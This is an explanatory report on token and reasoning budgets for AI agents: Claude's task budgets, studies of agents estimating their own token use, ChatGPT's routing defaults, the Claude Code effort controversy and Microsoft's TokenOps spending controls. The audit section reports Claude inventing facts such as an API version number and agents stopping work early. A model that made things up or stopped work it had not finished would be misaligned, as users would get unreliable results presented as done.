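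If Claude ends its turn because its tokens have run out, the user can reply "Continue" to start a new turn. At present, though, the countdown still includes earlier turns for as long as they remain in the history. If the history contains 60,000 tokens of earlier work, a new budget of 100,000 would leave Claude with about 40,000.

### Advisory budget and hard limit

Anthropic calls the task budget a soft hint. Claude may exceed it when stopping partway through an action would do more damage than finishing, which is a sensible exception when, for example, it is halfway through changing a set of files. Anthropic says this happens occasionally but gives no rate.

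Anthropic recommends combining the task budget with max_tokens, the enforced limit on the output of each call. Its code sample sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a max_tokens of 128,000, so a single call could generate twice the budget before reaching the enforced limit.

Lowering max_tokens narrows the gap but again risks cutting Claude off mid-thought. For the two highest effort levels, Anthropic advises a max_tokens of at least 64,000. Capping the whole run still requires turn or dollar limits in software outside the model.

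Effort and task budget are meant to complement each other. Effort sets how thoroughly Claude works on each step, and the budget sets how much work it does in total. They also interact, because Claude thinks less as the budget runs down. The last steps of a long task, which may include checking the result, would get the least reasoning.

### Why the countdown differs from the bill

The countdown includes each token once, but Anthropic bills for the history every time the program sends it. In the audit, Anthropic would bill about 20,800 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, or 35,800 in all, while the countdown would include 19,000.

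The gap between the countdown and the bill widens with the number of calls. In the 40-call example from the opening section, the countdown would fall by about 120,000 tokens if tool results account for half of the growth in the history, while the bill would list 1.3 million. An 80-call run would lower the countdown by 240,000 tokens and use 4.2 million billed tokens, so doubling the budget can allow more than three times as many billed tokens.

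The countdown tracks the bill fairly well when caching works, because output then makes up most of the cost, but badly when caching fails. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the output of the 40-call run costs $4. Its input costs $0.24 if Claude reads all of it from the cache and $9.60 if it reads none.

The countdown also counts cheap and expensive tokens equally. On Fable 5.2, a thousand tokens of reasoning cost 4 cents, and a thousand tokens of tool output cost 0.8 cents when Claude first reads them. An agent that uses its budget on thinking can cost several times as much as one that uses the same budget on reading files.

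### Setting the budget and leaving it alone

Anthropic suggests choosing a budget by running a sample of typical tasks without one, adding up the output tokens and tool results for each, and starting at the 99th percentile. A budget that high would mainly limit the rare runaway run, and the developer can then test lower ones.

Changing the budget during a task is possible but expensive. The budget's value is part of the text the server gives the model, so changing it invalidates the cache, as changing the effort level normally does. On Fable 5.2, a history of 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents to read from the cache and at least 80 cents to process again. Developers who updated the remaining budget themselves before each call would pay the higher price every time. Anthropic advises setting the total once and letting the server do the counting.

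The developer must supply the remaining token budget in one case, when a long task outgrows the model's context window and the developer's program replaces older messages with a summary. The server can no longer count the tokens used in the deleted messages. If the total is 128,000 and the deleted messages used 45,000, the program has to report that 83,000 remain and repeat that figure on every later call until it next deletes messages.

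Task budgets are still in beta. They work on most Claude models since Opus 4.7, but not on Sonnet 5, and only for developers who call the models directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's best-known agent, does not support them.

### Can an agent tell how much it still needs?

A countdown shows an agent how much of its budget is left, but to pace itself well, the agent also needs an accurate estimate of how much the rest of the task will use. Without one, it may explore too widely at the start or keep working on a task it cannot finish.

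Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this ability on four kinds of task in five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the agent pushes boxes onto targets within 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it looks up facts to answer questions within 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, it repairs software. In Warehouse, built from a real electronics distributor's sales data, it orders and ships stock for several months under limits on spending, time and storage space.

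The researchers let each agent work without a limit and recorded the run. They then replayed the recording to the same model, pausing after every turn but the last. At each pause, the model saw the history, the usage of each completed turn and a limit. It had to estimate a range for the tokens or other resources it still needed, or answer that it could no longer finish within the limit. The researchers compared each answer with what the recorded run went on to use. They asked the questions only during the replay because answering them in the original run would have used tokens and distorted the totals.

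The models were too optimistic about their remaining need, underestimating it more often than they overestimated it in all 20 combinations of model and task and at every stage of the runs. The two Claude models came closest to balance. On the same kind of task, weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones.

Their ranges usually missed the true figure as well. On successful software repairs, the range contained it 44.3% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30.3% for Opus 4.7, 22.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6.5% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2 led partly because its ranges were wider, and Opus did better on a score that penalises width.

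Seeing more of the run did not reliably improve the models' judgments of whether they could finish. Gemini's score for these judgments on Sokoban puzzles rose from 40.0% on the first turn to 61.9% over the whole run, while Qwen3's score on software repairs fell from 47.6% to 35.1%.

Agents were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, after using 60% of the budget, the models still predicted more than 70% of the time that they would finish. They mostly switched to predicting failure only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

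### How budget sense relates to ability

Lin and colleagues report only a weak link between how good an agent is and how well it senses its budget, with a correlation of about 0.35, but they describe that correlation inconsistently. In the introduction, it is between task success and how often the model's ranges contained the true figure. Elsewhere, it is between task success and the model's judgments of whether it could finish. In a third passage, it is between those judgments and the ranges, leaving out task success.

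The third description fits the data best. In the paper's scores, the judgments and the ranges correlate at 0.33 across all 20 combinations. Task success correlates at about 0.44 with the ranges and 0.45 with the judgments, but these figures cover only 15 combinations because Warehouse has no separate measure of success.

The headline figure therefore seems to describe how two kinds of budget sense relate to each other. The paper's broader conclusion still stands, but the evidence for it is thin. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. The evidence also depends on one model, Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest success rate on all three tasks and gave mostly poor ranges. Without it, the correlation between success and the ranges falls to about zero.

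### Stopping when the agent gives up

Late and optimistic estimates can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had stopped each run the first time the model predicted that it could not finish.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
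| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The last column gives the share of individual answers that were wrong, and a single wrong answer ends a run. Overall, the policy would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a failed task costs the developer. Suppose 100 runs cost a dollar each and 60 succeed, so each success costs $1.67. If early stopping halves the cost of the 40 failures and turns three successes into failures, the 57 remaining successes cost about $1.40 each. The developer saves 16% per success but has three more tasks to redo, by hand or with another agent.

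A developer should expect smaller savings than these figures show, for two reasons. First, the figures do not subtract the compute used to ask the model for an estimate after every turn, which requires sending it the history again each time. Second, the Warehouse runs had no natural point of failure, so the researchers set targets that half of the runs could not meet. The Warehouse runs supply 64 of each model's failures, between a fifth and two fifths of the total, and savings there were among the largest. In Search-R1, where runs were short, the policy saved almost nothing.

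The policy also differs from a task budget because software outside the model asks the model a direct question and acts on the answer. A task budget leaves the model to make both the judgment and the decision while it works. An agent may estimate correctly when asked but keep working if nobody asks.

Training might improve the estimates. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on examples from the puzzle game Sokoban. Its accuracy in judging whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%, and the share of its ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47%. The skill transferred poorly, with models trained on one kind of task keeping only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another. A vendor could presumably train on far more varied tasks, but an agent may still judge its budget least accurately on work unlike its training.

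These results test Claude's task budgets only indirectly. The agents did the original work without a limit, so the study measures their estimates, not their behaviour under a countdown. A model that cannot predict its own token use might still pace itself tolerably with simple rules, such as writing its report when 10,000 tokens remain. Two of the four tasks also had limits far below Anthropic's minimum of 20,000 tokens. The software repairs are closest to the intended use, and there even Opus 4.7, which supports task budgets, gave a range that missed the true figure more than two thirds of the time.

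### Forecasting from outside the agent

A separate program can make the estimate instead. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained small statistical models on 11,712 recorded agent runs. The forecaster uses features such as the length of the request, the agent's recent actions, the failures so far and the items left on its to-do list. It makes no calls to a language model, and updating the forecast after each of the agent's calls takes about 33 milliseconds in total per run.

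TokenCast forecasts the input and output tokens that the vendor records for each call, so its total includes the resent history that a task budget ignores. In GPT-5.4's runs on SWE-bench Verified, input made up 99% of all tokens. The main difficulty is that text the agent adds early on makes every later call longer. TokenCast handles this by splitting a run into parts and keeping three numbers for each:

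- n, the number of calls in the part
- g, how much the history grows during the part
- b, the tokens the part uses beyond what it would use if every call sent only the history that existed at its start

When part B follows part A, the combined extra use is:

b(A and B) = b(A) + b(B) + n(B) × g(A)

Anthropic's audit shows how the rule works. Excluding the user's 20-token instruction, the first request uses 5,000 tokens, and the next one starts with a history of 7,800. Requests 2 and 3 together use 30,800 tokens, of which 15,600 come from sending that history twice, so they add 15,200 of their own. The rule gives 5,000 + 15,200 + 2 × 7,800 = 35,800, which matches the billed total. The last term counts the history left by the first request, which is resent with each later one, and a forecaster that omits it will underestimate long runs.

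Across four sets of tasks and six models, TokenCast's average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best competing method before a run started, but 27.8% smaller for forecasts made after each completed call. For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, where a typical run used between 245,000 and 315,000 tokens, TokenCast's forecast of the total was off by an average of 144,000 tokens at the start. Once the run was under way, its forecast of the remaining tokens was off by 80,000. GPT-5.4's own estimates were off by 152,000 at the start and 126,000 later.

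Ouyang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. At the start of a task, its ranges contained the figure 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for TokenCast's. Part of the difference is that TokenCast adjusted its ranges on a separate set of tasks, which made them about twice as wide, while GPT-5.4 had no such adjustment. Still, GPT-5.4 was right only about half the time when it should have been right 90% of the time, so it was a poor judge of its own token use. This agrees with the overoptimism that Lin and colleagues found.

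The researchers then replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven budgets. Stopping runs based on TokenCast's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than stopping them at a fixed limit, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. However, GPT-5.4 repaired the software correctly in only about 40% of its runs, so many of the runs allowed to finish had produced a wrong repair.

The forecaster also needs training data from the kind of work it will be used on. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its error was 31% larger than the agents' own when forecasting the next call and 47% larger when forecasting the rest of the run. After training on 20 tasks from the new area, it forecast both more accurately than the agents did.

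Such a forecaster is hard to combine with a task budget because its best forecasts come after the run has begun, when changing the budget would invalidate the cache. Effort is easier to adjust. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 and later models accept a new effort level between responses without losing the cached history. Several Claude models do the same in beta, though AWS notes that they do not accept a new task budget this way. A program could therefore lower the effort when the forecast rises too far. Ouyang and colleagues have not yet connected their forecasts to a running agent.

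## Defaults set by the vendor: ChatGPT's router and Claude Code's effort setting

Most users of an AI product never change its reasoning settings, so the vendor's default is in effect their reasoning budget. The vendor can change that default for everyone at once. OpenAI did so in August 2025, when it made ChatGPT choose automatically when to reason. Four months later it removed the feature for people on the free plan and the cheapest subscription. Anthropic did so in March 2026, when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, and it restored the old default after five weeks of complaints.

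### How ChatGPT's router chose a model

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a growing menu. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025, made that choice for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picked between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over.

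OpenAI kept training the router on how often users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct. Training on switches and preferences favors whatever pleases the user at the time. If people dislike waiting, the router may learn to assign less reasoning, even where more would have prevented an error they didn't notice.

Users objected within days. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that some found the routing opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that nobody has an incentive to let a company choose for them, because platforms push people to the cheapest option whenever they can. On 12 August, OpenAI added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking. ChatGPT also began to show which model had written an answer when the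 user hovered over the regenerate button.

The router does not appear to have reduced reasoning overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Free users did not have to change a setting to get the extra reasoning. The figures do not measure whether the router chose the right questions for reasoning, and a subscriber who used to pick a reasoning model every time could still have received less reasoning on Auto.

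### Why free users lost the router

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic routing for the free plan and for Go, its cheapest subscription. GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, then answered every request unless the user selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the aim as maximising choice. This reason is weak, since free users could already select Thinking manually and lost the automatic option.

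OpenAI gave WIRED a different reason, saying that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder's summary of WIRED's report added cost as a motive, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treated cost as the main one.

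A small rise in the share of reasoned answers can be expensive. If a reasoned answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, and Altman's percentages apply to answers, then going from 1% to 7% reasoned answers raises the average cost from 1.09 to 1.63 times that of a fast answer. The total bill rises by about half, and free users pay no subscription fees to cover it. Cost and users' impatience were both reasons to remove the router, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. The claim about daily users comes from a single unnamed source.

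For safety, the router had also sent conversations to reasoning models when users showed signs of acute distress. OpenAI had already changed this in October 2025, after updating GPT-5 Instant to handle such conversations as well as the reasoning model. When it ended routing for free users, it said GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

### Later changes and what ChatGPT does now

OpenAI also adjusted the amount of reasoning for people who had deliberately chosen a reasoning model. The table follows its release notes.

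| Date | Change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | Default thinking time drops from Extended to a new, shorter level called Standard | Plus subscribers using GPT-5 Thinking |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends | Free and Go |
| 10 January 2026 | Standard and Light thinking times fall, and Extended falls by mistake | Users of GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| 3 February 2026 | Standard falls again | Users of GPT-5.2 Thinking |
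| 4 February 2026 | Extended returns to its earlier level | Users of GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends, except for safety | Plus and Pro |

OpenAI said it made the September 2025 change because some users found the answers too slow, and the January change because users preferred faster responses. The amount of reasoning at a named level such as Standard could therefore change, and someone who chose Standard in December and kept that setting got less reasoning by February. The release notes have no entry for 10 January and first mention the reduction on 4 February, so users who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than they had asked for during those 25 days, without notice in the release notes.

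ChatGPT now mostly lets users choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider for paying users. Plus subscribers can choose Instant, Medium or High, and the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans add Extra High and a separate Pro level. Free and Go users get Instant answers and can press a Think button for harder questions. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected.

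The lowest reasoning level also improves with each new model. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-6.2 in ordinary chats. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.2 scored 65% on professional tasks at the lowest level, up from 52% for GPT-6, as Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026) reports. Users on paid plans that include GPT-6.2 get this improvement even if they never move the slider. OpenAI has given no date for bringing the model to the free and Go plans, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, which puts ChatGPT's total users at 1.2 billion.

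### Research on choosing the effort automatically

OpenAI's retreat does not settle whether software can allocate reasoning well. The idea is older than GPT-5. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that systems combining several models date from around 2018. RouteLLM, an open-source project from 2024, trained routers on people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers. The routers sent easy questions to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one.

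An agent needs more than one effort decision per question, so *Ares* (2026) sets the effort at each step. On one benchmark for agents it scored 41.3, close to the 42.7 for constant high effort. Constant medium effort scored 34.0 and constant low effort 8.0. Choosing the level at random scored 30.7, little better than the 28.2 average of the three fixed levels, so mixing levels does little by itself. Ares scored far higher because it matched the level to the step.

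Low effort was not enough for most of these tasks, so mistakes in allocation have serious consequences. A chat router that misjudges a question can spoil one answer, but an agent that reasons too little at an early step may carry the error through all the later ones.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code sends an effort level with every request, and Anthropic chooses the default. It set the default to high when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used up their allowance quickly.

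On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium and explained why in a notice inside the program. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later reported that in the tests behind this decision, medium effort performed slightly worse than high effort on most tasks but was much faster and avoided the occasional very long waits. Anthropic published no figures from these tests, so outsiders can't tell how much worse medium effort performed or which tasks were most affected.

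Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector in the interface to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the high default and said that lowering it had been the wrong trade-off. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, had an even higher default, xhigh.

By then a second problem had begun. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can use it at later steps to take into account why it made an edit. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The vendor's cache would have expired by then, so sending less history would make the restart cheaper. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful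 and repetitive and made odd tool choices.

The bug probably also raised costs. Removing reasoning from the history invalidated the cache at every turn, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits faster than expected. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

The third change limited the length of Claude's visible text. Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time. On one evaluation, the length limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by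 3%. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

None of these changes affected developers who call the models directly, because the defaults and the faulty code were in Anthropic's own products. On 23 April, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits. It also promised to test every change to its instructions separately on each model, have more staff use the public version of the program, and gradually release any change that might lower quality.

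### The audit of 6,852 session logs

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chip company AMD, who wrote on GitHub that Claude Code "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks", as TechRadar reported. Laurenzo's evidence was an analysis of 6,852 session logs from 30 January to 1 April 2026. The logs belonged to Ben Vanik, who had Claude write the analysis and posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

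The work was demanding systems programming, such as writing GPU drivers. Agents often ran for more than 30 minutes without supervision and had to follow more than 5,000 words of project rules. The analysis covers 234,760 tool calls and divides the logs into periods. Its main measure is the number of files the agent read per edit, because a careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it.

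| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

By the end of March, the user was interrupting 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls. Vanik had also set up a script that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and made the agent continue. The script triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and had never triggered before then.

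Vanik and Laurenzo attributed the decline to shorter reasoning. Claude Code began leaving the reasoning text out of the logs on 5 March, and by 12 March the logs contained none of it. Each block of reasoning still carried a signature, a string of characters that Anthropic attaches to it. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971. The analysis used this relationship to estimate the typical length of the hidden blocks. The median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March, and was about 600 after 12 March.

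Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning saved the time needed to write summaries but did not affect how much the model thought. He named two changes that could have reduced the reasoning. Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. Medium effort had then become the default, on 3 March according to Cherny and 4 March according to Anthropic's later account. Cherny defended medium as the best balance for most users and advised those who wanted more reasoning to raise the setting.

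### Other explanations for the decline

The logs show a real change in how Vanik's agents worked, but they aren't evidence that the lower effort setting caused it, because most of the decline came before the setting was lowered. The table lists the weekly number of files read per edit alongside Anthropic's changes.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes in that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
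| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort falls to medium, and reasoning starts to disappear from the logs |
| 9 March | 2.2 | The last visible reasoning disappears |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | The bug that erases reasoning begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The steepest fall came in the first two weeks, before any of the changes Cherny named. Estimated reasoning length had also reached its lowest point by 1 to 5 March and did not fall further under medium effort. Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, but it arrived with a new model, so the figures don't show whether the fall came from a change in how Claude allocates reasoning or from other differences between the models.

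The baseline is also weak because it comes from a much smaller sample. Dividing the reported number of edits to unread files by their share of all edits gives totals of about 1,160 edits in the good period, 14,400 in the next and 14,900 in the one after. Vanik mentions that Claude had deleted the logs for January, which contained much of the earlier work.

Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Someone supervising ten agents gives each one less attention and may write vaguer instructions, and the agents may work on less familiar code. These changes would lead to more interruptions even if the model had stayed the same.

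Some of the analysis doesn't hold up. It counts 1,498 model requests in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes the 80-fold rise partly to wasted work. But Vanik typed 5,608 prompts in February, and each prompt needs at least one request, so the February logs must be incomplete. The script's count of zero before 8 March is also weak evidence, because Vanik wrote the script in response to the behaviour it detects and added each phrase after a particular incident.

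The analysis also argues that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy times. Before Anthropic hid the text, the typical signature length varied 2.6-fold across the hours of the day, and afterwards it varied 8.8-fold. The larger figure depends on one hour with 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with only 50, the later variation is also 2.6-fold.

The estimates of reasoning length are more credible because they rest on a strong correlation. But that correlation comes from blocks logged before the text disappeared, and it would be misleading if Anthropic had since changed what the signature contains. The visible text was probably Anthropic's summary, so the character counts are only a rough guide to how much the model reasoned.

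The data support a narrower claim, that between the second and third periods, with about 14,000 edits in each, the share of edits made to unread files rose from 24% to 34% and interruptions tripled. Medium effort could explain this, and Laurenzo said that every senior engineer on the team had reported similar experiences, but running more agents at once could explain it equally well. A fair test would have run the same tasks at both effort levels on the same model. Anthropic had done something like this and found only a slight loss, but its tests of the brevity instruction had found nothing until it widened them.

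The audit included a request that Anthropic report the number of thinking tokens with every response, so that users could check the depth of reasoning without seeing the reasoning itself. Such a count would have made the estimates from signatures unnecessary. Anthropic's usage records for developers now include one.

### Turns with no reasoning

Cherny's most specific evidence was of a problem that the effort setting could not explain. After a user sent in the identifiers of faulty sessions, Cherny read five transcripts and found that every request was set to high effort. Claude had still invented facts in some turns, including a version number for the payment company Stripe's API, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. It had not reasoned at all in those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

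At high effort, Claude is supposed to think almost every time, but Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning to certain turns. A possible reason is that a request for a version number looks simple. But a model that does not know the number needs at least enough reasoning to realise that it should look it up. This problem would be easy to miss in an average, since a session with plenty of reasoning overall can still contain a few turns with none.

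Five transcripts from sessions that a user had already flagged can't show how often this happens, or whether turns without reasoning are usually wrong. Simple steps often need no reasoning. Cherny suggested temporarily using a setting that replaced adaptive thinking with a fixed reasoning budget. One user said it made a huge difference. Another soon reported further poor sessions with it, including one in which Claude invented an answer without doing any research and one in which it repeatedly corrected itself. Anthropic's later account of the three faults does not mention the problem.

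### Speed for one public, depth for the other

OpenAI concluded that free ChatGPT users preferred quick answers to better-reasoned ones, while Claude Code users told Anthropic they would rather start from high effort and lower it for simple tasks. According to Fortune (2026), some of Claude Code's heaviest users cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

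The difference makes sense given what each group was doing. Someone who asks ChatGPT a casual question notices a wait of a minute but may never notice a small error. A programmer who leaves an agent to work for half an hour hardly notices an extra minute, but a wrong edit can take hours to repair. One Claude Code user wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had lost perhaps a day of work because of the lower default, and that they had first noticed the change through the drop in quality, despite Anthropic's notice.

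Neither group of users was uniform. Some Plus subscribers complained that GPT-5 Thinking was too slow, and Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's effort because some programmers found the waits unbearable. The evidence about ChatGPT comes from OpenAI and one unnamed source, who described how a very large number of people behaved, while the evidence about Claude Code comes mostly from users who complained. Most Claude Code users stayed on medium even after Anthropic pointed out the setting, and fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users had used reasoning models before the router chose for them. These users may have been content, or they may simply have left the setting alone, as most people do.

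Flat subscription fees complicate the choice of default because the vendor bears the cost of extra reasoning up to the user's limit. In March, Vanik paid 400 dollars in subscriptions for usage that Vanik's analysis valued at about 42,000 dollars at per-token prices. Vanik argued that people with demanding work would pay significantly more for guaranteed deep thinking, and that shallow thinking saves the vendor nothing if the agent needs ten requests to do the work of one. According to Fortune, Anthropic has since moved its business customers towards usage-based pricing, which one analyst estimated could triple heavy users' costs. Under usage-based pricing, the customer has to decide how much reasoning a task is worth.

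## Microsoft's TokenOps: one cost limit for a whole agent run

A company that pays by the token needs to be able to stop an expensive task while it is still running. An agent that gets a poor result from a tool may keep retrying, and after a few hundred calls it may have spent more than the task was worth, although no single call looked unusual. Microsoft built TokenOps to put one cost limit on the whole run. It described the system in a 2026 article and published the code.

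*Token Budgets* catalogues 110 reports of such losses, and retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. In another incident, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the program kept compacting its own history. Developers often fixed the faults within days, but the study found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is partly because the catalogue consists of reported losses.

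### Limits on accounts and on steps

The usual control is a monthly cap on an account, a team or an API key, the credential that identifies a customer's program to the vendor. The cap covers every program that uses the key, so a runaway agent could spend most of a $5,000 cap by the third of the month, and the cap would soon stop the other agents too. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) also warns that project limits may not take effect immediately and that spending alerts do not stop requests.

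Many companies send their model calls through a gateway, a server between their programs and the vendors, which can count, redirect or refuse requests. LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare each offer one. Microsoft objects that a gateway tracks spending by key, team or user, while one run may use several keys, vendors and servers. It concedes that LiteLLM's team budgets can cap a loop if all the calls use the same team's key. Its references also include LiteLLM's budgets for agent sessions, so the gap between gateways and TokenOps is probably narrower than Microsoft's comparison suggests.

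Some agent frameworks limit the number of steps instead, but one step can cost far more than another. *Token Budgets* ran the same retry loop under several controls with a cap of about half a cent. Under step limits, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap. Controls that added up the cost after each call kept spending much closer to the cap, but they always let through the call that exceeded it.

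### A run identifier and a shared ledger

TokenOps gives each run an identifier that goes with every call, including calls by sub-agents and by agents on other servers. A shared ledger records the cost of each call under that identifier, along with the agent and step that made it, so an operator can trace spending to a specific agent and call. The same records support budgets for a type of agent or a group of users. *FinOps for AI Agents* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a conference talk by two Microsoft engineers, gives the example of conference attendees who share one budget while trying out a preview agent.

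TokenOps controls spending through policies, each of which pairs a detector that reads the ledger with an action. The policies run outside the path of the request, so the agent doesn't wait for them. A thin wrapper around the program that calls the model then applies their decisions. Before each call, the wrapper reads the run's spending and allows the call, shrinks it, sends it to a cheaper model or refuses it. After the call, it records the true cost. The developer adds the wrapper once and doesn't change the agent's own code.

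Developers can also wrap tools, which lets a policy cut material before it enters the history. Chawla and Koul described a search tool that returns 20 passages, of which the model uses only the first five. TokenOps can propose a limit of five, and a component called the governor applies it if the developer has allowed that kind of change. The example assumes that the other 15 passages are useless, and Chawla and Koul gave no general way to check this in the talk.

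Microsoft distinguishes steering from halting. Steering changes the next call, for instance by using a cheaper model or a shorter prompt, so that the run can continue. Halting blocks every further call in the run until an operator resumes it. TokenOps tries steering first, because halting a legitimate run causes the kind of outage the operator wanted to avoid. Operators can also start in a preview mode, which logs the actions the policies would have triggered without applying them.

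### Two agents with the same two dollars

An early version of TokenOps had a bug that shows why the ledger must be shared. In Microsoft's test system, a research agent searched the web and handed its findings to a summariser running as a separate process. Both used the same run identifier, and the run had a budget of $2. But each process counted its own spending in memory, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 and still pass every check.

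Microsoft moved the count into one ledger that both agents read and update. If the research agent has spent $1.70, the summariser now starts with 30 cents, and if its next call could cost more than that, TokenOps can halt the run before the summariser spends anything. The ledger keeps the total correct but reserves nothing for the summary, so a research agent that uses up the budget leaves the user with search results and no report. The developer could prevent this by giving each agent its own share, but then one share might go unused while the other runs out.

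A shared count isn't sufficient when agents work at the same time. *Token Budgets* tested three sub-agents with a joint cap of 0.06 cents. Each found that nothing had been spent yet and made a call costing 0.023 cents. Together they exceeded the cap in all 30 trials, spending 0.069 cents. The researchers then made each sub-agent reserve money before its call, using a lock that lets only one program at a time check the total and reserve. No trial exceeded the cap. But each reservation was 0.031 cents, so only one sub-agent per trial could run, although the cap would have covered two calls at their true cost.

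*Agent libOS* (2026) makes the same distinction between a reservation and a check, which holds no money back. To save time, each TokenOps process by default reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger just after the call, so two agents can act on outdated totals. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip. Even then, two agents that read it at the same moment could both go ahead unless the ledger also reserved the money.

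OpenAI's guide works through a reservation for a single run. A support ticket has a budget of 2 cents. A reply needs 1,200 input tokens and may generate up to 250 output tokens. At the guide's invented prices of 8 dollars per million for the most expensive kind of input and 20 dollars for output, the worst case is:

(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

The controller reserves 1.46 cents, the reply costs 1 cent, and the controller returns the rest to the budget. One cent is left, so the controller refuses the next request, even though a second reply like the first would have cost exactly that much.

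OpenAI advises reserving 25,000 tokens for its reasoning models. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, that would tie up a dollar per call, half the budget in Microsoft's example. If the connection fails and the cost stays unknown, OpenAI's controller blocks the run and keeps the reservation, because the vendor may still charge for the call.

### The policies and a runaway run

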